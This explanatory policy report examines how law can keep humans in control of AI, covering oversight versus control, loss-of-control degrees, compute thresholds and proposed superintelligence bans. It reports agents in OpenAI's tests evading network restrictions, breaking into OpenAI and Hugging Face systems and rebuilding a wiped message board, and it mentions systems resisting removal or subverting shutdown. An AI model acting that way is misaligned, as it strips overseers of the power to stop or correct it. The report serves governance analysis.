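# Keeping humans in control of AI: legal and political criteria for development and deployment

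## What human control over AI means and how to test for it

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of identified people or institutions to direct, change or stop an AI system, and to decide which systems to build next. Part of this control comes from engineers, who build systems that respond to correction. The rest comes from law and politics, which determine who may order a system stopped, who must monitor it, who is accountable if nobody monitors it, and how the public can change those arrangements.

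Much of the debate concerns general-purpose models, which learn from large amounts of text and other data and can then write, program and plan across many subjects. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and laws often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The developer is the company that builds and trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The deployer puts a system based on the model to use, and may be a hospital, a bank, a ministry or the developer itself. An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction.

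### Control of a system and control of the path

People can control an AI system in operation by correcting its output, taking away its access to a database, or switching it off. They can also control the path of development by deciding which more capable systems companies build, how fast, and on what conditions. A society can have control over the systems in operation and still lose control over the path of development.

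In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how each company can slow its own work but not the others', so a company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Even if each company could switch off any of its models within a minute, and every system in operation were therefore under control, nobody would control the pace of AI development.

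Lawmakers need to know whether anyone controls AI now. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection from earlier writing that people cannot lose control they never had, which has some force here but changes little for lawmakers. Governments hold part of that control. A legislature can bind companies on its own territory, though not their rivals abroad. The companies it can bind are already spending on the assumption that development will be fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

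The two kinds of control may also merge. Scientific American describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. Past that point, a failure to control the systems in operation would also be a failure to control the development of their successors.

### Oversight and control

Laws on AI often require human oversight, which differs from control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) cites one definition of control from management research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while oversight in that field means monitoring what others do. For AI, the paper distinguishes the two by timing and purpose. Control works before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, for instance by setting a hard limit on what a program can do or requiring a person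 to approve each step. Oversight happens at the level of policy and governance, or after the event, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid future ones. Examples of oversight include appeals to a human reviewer and liability.

Oversight can prevent harm only if the people overseeing a system can also control it. An automatic monitor may alert an engineer within a second, but the alert is useless unless the engineer can halt the process. Late detection may be enough when errors are easy to undo. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer after discovering it, for example, but nobody can reverse the spread of stolen model weights.

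Putting a person into the process does not guarantee human control. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person formally approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, run too fast for anyone to intervene. Others are too hard to follow, as when a language model changes code in a large program and even the program's developers cannot foresee the effects. They argue that the European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight without clearly defining what that oversight requires, which leaves standards bodies to work out what would count.

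They admit that their line between oversight and control is not always sharp. A quality inspector at the end of a factory line provides oversight if "the system" means the machinery, and control if it includes the inspector. A simpler test for drafters is whether the overseer can still change the outcome. If so, oversight amounts to control. Otherwise, it may yield useful records and lessons, but a statute should not rely on it to prevent anything.

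### What a controller needs

Being able to stop an AI system is only a small part of controlling it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not be met anyway, and to reach them reliably. They draw on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, to set out four requirements for control.

A thermostat illustrates three of them. First, somebody must be able to set a goal, such as 20°C give or take two degrees, and reset it when needs change. Second, the system needs a working control loop, in which it senses the temperature, selects an action, acts, and senses again. Third, it needs enough capacity to handle whatever happens in its surroundings, which the cybernetics literature calls requisite variety. A system lacks this if its heater is too weak for a blizzard, or if its heater is powerful but its sensor takes only one reading a year. Only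 the capacity that the system will actually use counts, so a strong heater locked at half power should be judged by its output at half power.

A delivery company illustrates the fourth requirement, goal alignment. The company sets routes and deadlines, but its drivers have their own aims, and parcels arrive on time only if those aims are compatible with the company's where they overlap. Because the company cannot steer every truck, it uses pay and rules to keep the aims compatible. But if the rules are so tight that drivers have no discretion, they cope badly with a closed road.

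Chin and colleagues also express the idea as a function, f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for reaching it. The value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system is reliable. An organisation controls a goal if some system available to it gives "yes", and it can control one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. The notation shows why "are humans in control?" has no answer until someone specifies which humans and which goal, though it does not measure anything. For example, a developer may control how its model answers customers while the public has no control over what the developer trains next.

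This definition is very wide. It catches cases that others miss, such as courts that lose control of their own work because fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms them, even though no AI system has gained control of anything. But many ordinary institutional failures would also qualify, so the definition works better as a checklist for designing a regime than as a trigger for legal penalties.

### Degrees of loss of control

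Penalties and reporting duties need a narrower concept, but official texts differ on what it should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably. A US bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, would cover very common behavior.

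Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to bring order to this by looking at the concrete scenarios people fear. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were specific enough to estimate their economic damage. They graded these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

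| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can contain easily | A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Human extinction |

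The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues reached this figure by adjusting a 2011 US government threshold for a national-level event, $1 billion, for inflation. Of the twelve scenarios, eight fell in the bounded range, four in the strict range, and none counted as a deviation. Stix and colleagues would therefore exclude deviations from the legal concept, though they grant that some may be early warnings of something worse.

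The scale uses one cost estimate per scenario for both severity and persistence, so it cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a lasting one. Cost also measures damage done, which can be a poor guide to danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. People stopped the incident, but a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that their success offers no assurance about more capable systems, a concern that a threshold in dollars cannot capture.

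Even a rough scale is better than none, however. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends different legal obligations for each degree of loss of control, because a law that treats them all alike can lead to overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for serious ones.

Experts disagree about how likely the higher degrees are. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Their main criticism was that results from artificial tests may not carry over to real use. The studies only cover systems up to mid-2025, though, and some of the missing evidence has since come from the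 agents that broke into a real company's systems a year later.

Uuk and colleagues considered only active loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could bring about loss of control on purpose, by choosing to release highly autonomous systems. A law that covers only systems that work against oversight will therefore miss part of the problem, including any gradual loss of influence by the public. Control also differs from alignment, which means that a system pursues the goals its developers intend. Strong enough safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control, and a system that obeys its owner perfectly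 gives no control to people who have no say over that owner.

### Five questions for any control regime

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Their definition also includes accountability for failing to do so. The five questions below build on that definition, but their arrangement is this report's own.

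- Authority: who may direct or stop the system?
- Information: will they know when to act?
- Ability: can they act in time and with effect?
- Duty: must they act, and do they answer for failing to?
- Revision: can the public later change the arrangement by lawful means?

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to decide on small loans. One week, a faulty data feed makes the system refuse nearly everyone from one district.

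The bank's rules might give a loan officer authority to overturn a single refusal and the head of credit authority to suspend the whole system. If the contract allows only the vendor to suspend it, the bank cannot stop a system that makes its lending decisions. Getting the right information is harder than assigning authority. Each officer sees a few refusals, all of which look reasonable, and the pattern appears only if somebody compares refusal rates by district every week. Raw signals are not enough either. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

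The ability to stop an AI system depends on whether the organization can work without it. A bank that has kept staff who can assess loans by hand can suspend its system and continue lending. Without those staff, it can stop the system only by stopping lending, and its managers will hesitate. A drill is therefore better evidence of control than a clause in a manual; Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Control also requires a duty to act, so that the head of credit may not simply look at the figures and wait for next quarter. Somebody must be responsible for acting on them, a regulator or court must be able to ask why nobody did, and refused applicants need access to a review that can change the result.

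Revision is the public's ability to change the rules for how banks use AI. Suppose all of a bank's safeguards work, but voters come to think that no machine should refuse a loan without giving reasons. A legislature can require reasons, provided banks still have another way to lend and no long-term contract or treaty prevents the change. If every bank depends on the same vendor and no longer knows how to lend without it, the public keeps the legal right to change the rules but loses much of the practical power to do so.

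A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a manager with a strict duty but no information can be blamed for what the system does but cannot control it. The test does not assess whether the people in control use their power well, or whether the system should have been built at all. It most closely resembles "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that this standard still has no universally accepted definition.

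### The legal tools

Lawmakers have a handful of instruments with which to secure good answers.

- A prohibition forbids a system or a use outright.
- A licence forbids an activity until an authority has approved it.
- A duty permits the activity but requires certain conduct, such as testing, keeping logs or reporting incidents.
- A standard spells out, usually in technical detail, how to meet a duty.
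- Liability makes someone pay for harm after it has happened.
- A treaty binds states to one another, and through them the companies on their territory.

Real proposals often blur these categories. In June 2026 Amodei argued that government should be able to block dangerous AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a power resembles a licence if developers must wait for approval before release, and a case-by-case prohibition if they may go ahead until an official objects. A licence makes the developer wait while the model's safety is in doubt, whereas a power to object leaves the public exposed during that time. Liability leaves the public exposed for longest, since courts award damages only after the harm is done. That may be tolerable for a wrongly refused loan, which the bank can still grant, but it offers little protection against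 an irreversible loss of control.

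## Choosing which systems, companies and activities the law covers

Whichever tool lawmakers choose, they must first decide who and what it covers. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. A law meant to keep people in control of powerful AI can define its scope in four ways.

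- Training computation: the law covers any model whose training took more than a set number of operations.
- Capability: it covers any system able to do certain things.
- Use: it covers any system that somebody uses for a listed purpose, such as hiring or lending.
- Activity: it covers anyone who does a certain kind of work, such as running a powerful model inside the company, whether or not a product comes of it.

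### Training computation

A law can define which models it covers by the number of additions and multiplications used to train them. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

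Both states add a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train frontier models have some duties, but the heavier duties apply only to large developers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for estimating the computation behind many large language models:

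C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model weights) and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trains on. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

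6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold but only about a third of California's, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California law does not classify it as a frontier model. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, but an error of that size would not change either result. To reach California's threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

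The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, a developer can calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. By the Commission's figures, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about twelve weeks to train the model in the example. An inspector could compare such a figure with a company's cloud bills.

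The main attraction of counting operations is that a developer plans its computation in advance, so it knows before training starts whether the law will apply. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. Testing a finished model's abilities cannot give such early notice. But the Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from each operation.

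It therefore matters who can change the number. In the EU, the Commission can change it by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, and only the legislature can make them. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The EU's arrangement is better for a technology that changes this fast.

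### Capability

The AI Act's test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet this test. Its provider can try to show otherwise, for instance with benchmark results, but cannot rely on the model's safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's size and the quality or size of its training data.

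This approach follows the risk more closely than a count of operations, but someone has to measure the capability. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better only after its release. The comparison with "the most advanced models" is also a problem because that level rises over time. A provider could argue that last year's model no longer belongs in the class, even though it can help an attacker as much as it could when it was released.

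### Two definitions of superintelligence

Bills to ban artificial superintelligence, broadly AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks, depend entirely on defining it by capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill before the US Congress, gives two alternative definitions. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

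The test of human performance could well cover models already on sale, which write, program and solve mathematical problems better than most people do. A court could find that these models qualify today if they are compared with an average adult. They probably do not qualify if they are compared with the best specialist in every field, or if the domains include running a company for several years. The summary does not specify which humans count or how many domains make a "broad range", and the words about easy modification widen the definition further. The disempowerment test is much harder to meet, but nobody can run it directly, so a regulator would have to infer the result from tests of narrower skills.

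The campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the British Parliament, covers a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence.

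This definition would be hard to apply to an ordinary chatbot, so it suits a ban aimed at loss of control better than the other one does. But the draft does not make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. The definition also does not require a system to have broad intelligence or a will of its own, so a narrow military program that adapts to its surroundings and blinds air defences might qualify. A system that could sideline the courts and Parliament might not, because neither is on the list of authorities.

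The British draft also covers work on systems far less capable than the superintelligence it defines. It lists "precursor skills", including the ability to break into computer systems independently, and counts work designed to materially improve such a skill as facilitating superintelligence. Some models already have that skill, as OpenAI's agents showed when they got into Hugging Face's systems. A company that trains its next model to be better at hacking, even to find flaws for its clients, could therefore fall within the ban even if none of its systems could neutralise a police force. Ministers would have to make regulations prescribing precautions for developers, and could name tests and thresholds as evidence that a skill has improved. In practice, those regulations would determine the law's scope more than its definition of superintelligence would.

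### Use and activity

Some harmful systems are neither large nor especially capable. The bank's faulty loan system might need a billionth of the computation set as the AI Act's threshold, and it could not disempower anybody. A boundary based on use still covers it. The AI Act has such a boundary alongside its rules for general-purpose models. It classes a system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a listed purpose, such as credit scoring. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses apply from December 2027 and those for regulated products from August 2028.

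Rules based on use put the burden on whoever makes the consequential decision. They are also less blunt than rules further up the supply chain. In describing this trade-off, Curl and Rozenshtein note that a limit on model developers affects harmless and harmful uses alike. But a use-based law depends on identifying a use, and an AI agent that can both book travel and rewrite a hospital's database has no single purpose. When OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, nobody was using them for lending, hiring or any other purpose such a law would list.

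A law can cover that kind of event if it defines its scope by what the developer does. The British draft, for example, covers automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing and training other AI systems. Such research is covered if the systems influence its aims or methods and no person has specified or approved those aims and methods before each important stage.

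Under that condition, a manager who clicks "approve" at every stage without understanding the proposals might take the whole programme outside the definition. The same draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines precursor skills, and a drafter should add similar words to the definition of automated research. The phrase "to a substantial extent" will also cause disputes in companies where AI systems already write much of the code, and an inspector can settle them only by looking at the company's internal records.

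### How systems escape the boundary

**Gains after training.** A deployer can make a model more capable by giving it better tools, more time to reason or a program that lets it check its own work. These changes don't alter the weights, so they don't add to the count of training operations. Further training by the original developer does add to the count. If another company does the further training, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For the model in the worked example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Another company could therefore use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify the model, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk, without becoming its provider. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure faces a stricter limit of a third of 10^25 operations.

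**Small models copied from large ones.** In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "parent". Suppose the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If the parent is the 400-billion-parameter model and wrote one trillion of those tokens, generating them took roughly another 0.8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission counts the operations used to generate the data unless the data are publicly accessible, but it does not count those used to train the parent. The total of 2 × 10^24 is a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's, no matter how much of the parent's skill the student has acquired.

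New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, addressed this problem with a separate test for models derived from a larger one, with a limit of $5 million in computing costs, according to an article on Mondaq. The amended text drops that test. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, but left them to later legislation. The EU can at least designate dangerous student models individually, if the Commission finds them.

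**Systems assembled from several models.** Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who merges the weights of several models must add up their training computation. But a developer can instead keep the models separate and write a program that passes work among them. Eight models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each would all fall below the EU threshold, although their combined training computation would be more than seven times the threshold. The two superintelligence bills avoid this gap because they define an AI *system* by what it can do, however many models it contains.

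**Open weights.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, the law may still cover the developer but not what others do with the model. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. SB 53 has no exemption for open models, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required computing power to train the model. A small firm that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards has used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it appears to fall outside the definition. A capability test would cover the altered model in principle, but a regulator would still have to find every copy.

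### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it, and they may never sell it. The law should address this internal deployment separately, because a company's most capable model may be one that customers never see. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which found that an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

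| Law or bill | What brings a model within scope | Does it reach models that stay inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation | Disputed if the company never releases the model |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, but only large developers must assess internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, on the same pattern, from January 2027 |
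| Sanders-Casar summary | Human-level performance across many domains, or ability to disempower humanity | Yes, development is enough |
| British draft bill | Ability to neutralise named public authorities | Yes, development or operation is enough |

The two state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a release report for a model it uses only internally. But a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training the model, and frontier developers have other duties. These include reporting serious incidents and, for large developers, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use.

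Whether the AI Act covers models that no customer ever receives is less certain. Its duties for general-purpose models depend on a company placing the model on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. If the company later releases the model, the Commission regards everything from the start of the main training run as part of the same regulated lifecycle.

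The Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that screens job applicants for a developer's Dublin office would qualify. The answer is less clear for a model that only helps to design the next model. Its developer could call the work research, but a regulator could reply that the next commercial product depends on it.

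Apollo Research considers another objection, that running a model internally triggers no obligations because the Act mentions "putting into service" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. Apollo finds this unpersuasive because frontier developers rarely run a bare model. They build it into a system with tools and permissions, and the Act covers a system that its provider puts into service for its own use. The recitals support this reading by treating a provider's model as placed on the market once the provider puts its own system containing that model into service. The argument is good for a system in use in Europe but weaker for one that runs only in California. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the matter, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

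California and New York have the clearer rule, but their revenue test weakens it, because a company that keeps its best model for internal use may have little revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could train a model far above 10^26 operations and use it for AI research without having to give either state an assessment of the risks of internal use. New York's original test would have covered that laboratory, because it applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computation for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. A legislature worried about internal deployment should cover a developer that meets either test.

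## Deciding what may be developed: bans, pauses and licences

The European, Californian and New York laws described above let a company train any model it likes, provided it meets certain duties. Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 would make some kinds of AI development a crime, or forbid them until an authority approves them. None has become law, but any later attempt to legislate what companies may build will face the same problems.

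| Proposal | Bans for good | Forbids until an authority acts | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Charter for the company, then approval of each release |
| Human Control Over AI Act (US, planned) | Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations | Self-improving models | For both training and deployment |
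| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Nothing | None |

### The two American proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. The text is narrower than the early summary discussed in the previous section. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers systems that beat human performance in most domains, whereas the summary also covered systems that only match it across a broad range. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

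The bill's pause on advanced AI would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A charter normally applies to a company, as a bank charter does, so the department could presumably reject a badly run developer without first proving that a particular model is dangerous.

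The condition for ending the pause is a weak point because it depends on people who may not want to meet it. A president who dislikes the department could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving its posts empty. An industry in a hurry would press for whatever rules officials could finish fastest. A fixed date on which Congress must vote to extend or lift the pause would reduce both risks.

Breaking the proposed law could bring up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The phrase usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of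 any superintelligence.

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. On 29 September the bill was still a plan. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web, relied on a summary that Khanna had given to CNBC, and The Next Web had not seen the bill's text. The exact wording of the offences matters a great deal, but it was not yet available to examine.

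Khanna's agency would license both the training and deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Judged by the five questions, the auditors are the best part of the design, because they would give the agency information that does not pass through the company's management first. The bill would also create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and for anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before release. Khanna based the bill on talks with safety organisations, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives asked for.

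### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The clauses described here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft. Individual clauses may have changed since then, but the overall design seems to be the same. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the definition of superintelligence in the bill as introduced, which differs from the draft by one word ("capability" for "capabilities"). Its outline of the rest of the bill, including controls on precursors, new offences and a duty to seek an international agreement, is also consistent with the draft.

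The draft relies on criminal law, backed by ministerial powers to inspect companies and suspend their work, and has no licensing system. A person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Deploying or operating a superintelligent system is a separate offence.

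Below that level, ControlAI lists four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently of people. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions for developers, including filtering training data, making sure that training does not reward the behaviour, and watching for harmless abilities that could carry over into dangerous ones.

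Before setting these precautions by regulation, the minister must give Parliament a statement of the threats they address and the evidence that they are adequate and go no further than the threats require. The minister must then review that statement at least every six months. Few technology laws require such frequent review, and it gives Parliament regular material for deciding whether the restrictions still make sense.

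### One research project under the British bill

A firm in Leeds with forty staff might train a model to repair faults in hospital software, with no wish to build a superintelligence or a hacking tool. After the latest training run, the firm's own tests might still show that the model can break into networks that its predecessor could not.

A prosecutor might first consider the intentional offence, which covers work designed to improve a precursor skill. In this case the improvement was a side effect, so the charge should fail unless an internal plan shows that the firm set out to raise the model's score on attack tests. If such a plan exists, the firm could not use the benefit for hospitals or its compliance with a voluntary code as a defence.

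The firm is in greater danger from a charge of recklessness. The prosecutor has to establish that there was a substantial risk the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and that the firm either failed to give that risk due consideration or went ahead where a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would not have. But the draft presumes that the risk was substantial once the work has materially improved a precursor skill, meaning that an expert evaluator would consider the increase meaningful. The prosecutor would then not have to explain how a repair tool for hospitals might lead to a system that can neutralise the police.

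The draft does not make clear whether the firm could rebut this presumption. The next provision, on breaches of the prescribed precautions, expressly allows for "evidence to the contrary". The presumption of risk does not, so a court might decide that Parliament meant it to be final. A drafter should settle the point in the text, since a conviction can lead to life imprisonment.

The rest of the case depends on what the firm did. Suppose the regulations require developers to filter code for breaking into computers out of their training data, and the firm skipped this step to save time. If that breach was connected with the risk, it would establish recklessness unless the firm produced evidence to the contrary. If the firm followed every rule, the prosecutor would need other evidence, such as proof that the firm did not act on a test, halfway through the training run, that showed the model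 getting better at cyberattacks. The court would also consider extra precautions, but only those meant to prevent superintelligence. Keeping the finished model on an isolated network would not help the firm, because that only manages the danger once the system exists.

If the firm lets an AI system choose and run the next round of training experiments overnight, and the engineers look at the results in the morning, this could be automated AI research. The draft makes such research an offence without requiring the prosecutor to prove any risk of superintelligence or any gain in a dangerous skill. Yet the maximum penalties are the same as for building a superintelligence: life imprisonment for an individual and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The firm could stay within the law by having an engineer approve the aims and methods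 before each important stage, though this would slow its work somewhat.

Junior staff could also be liable. The draft treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an offence as having committed it. An employee who only prepared the training data would have to show that she did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that she was contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The judge must take her role into account, but only when passing sentence.

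After a conviction, the court must order the relevant weights, data, code and hardware to be forfeited and then destroyed, except for anything investigators need as evidence. But the draft defines these items as ones used in, or produced by, the development or operation of a superintelligent system. The Leeds firm never had such a system, so its lawyers could argue that there is nothing to destroy. If the aim is to eliminate models produced by forbidden research, the definition has to cover them too.

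### Why automated AI research became a legal target

As long as people design each new model, a manager or a public authority can decide not to build the next one. If AI systems design the experiments, run them and train their own successors, the chance to make that decision may pass before anyone outside the company knows about it. Rules on release cannot prevent this, because the work happens inside the company before release. All three proposals therefore address AI that improves AI, though in different words.

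Companies are already handing over some of this work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. The estimate covers only tasks that staff chose to hand over, not all of OpenAI's research. The company said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

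Google DeepMind has given two accounts of AI's role in its own progress that are hard to reconcile. It first reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It attributed the unusually strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organisational investment. Later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, although it usually means AI that builds them with little human input. This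 much looser usage may explain part of the difference between the two accounts.

This looseness would cause trouble in a statute. If Khanna's ban on models that "recursively self-improve" uses the term in Kavukcuoglu's sense, it would immediately cover ordinary work at the leading laboratories. If it uses the strict sense, it might apply to no existing model, and the authorities and companies could then argue over whether a model met the definition until it was too late to matter. The definition also has to make clear whether a model improves "itself" when it trains a different model.

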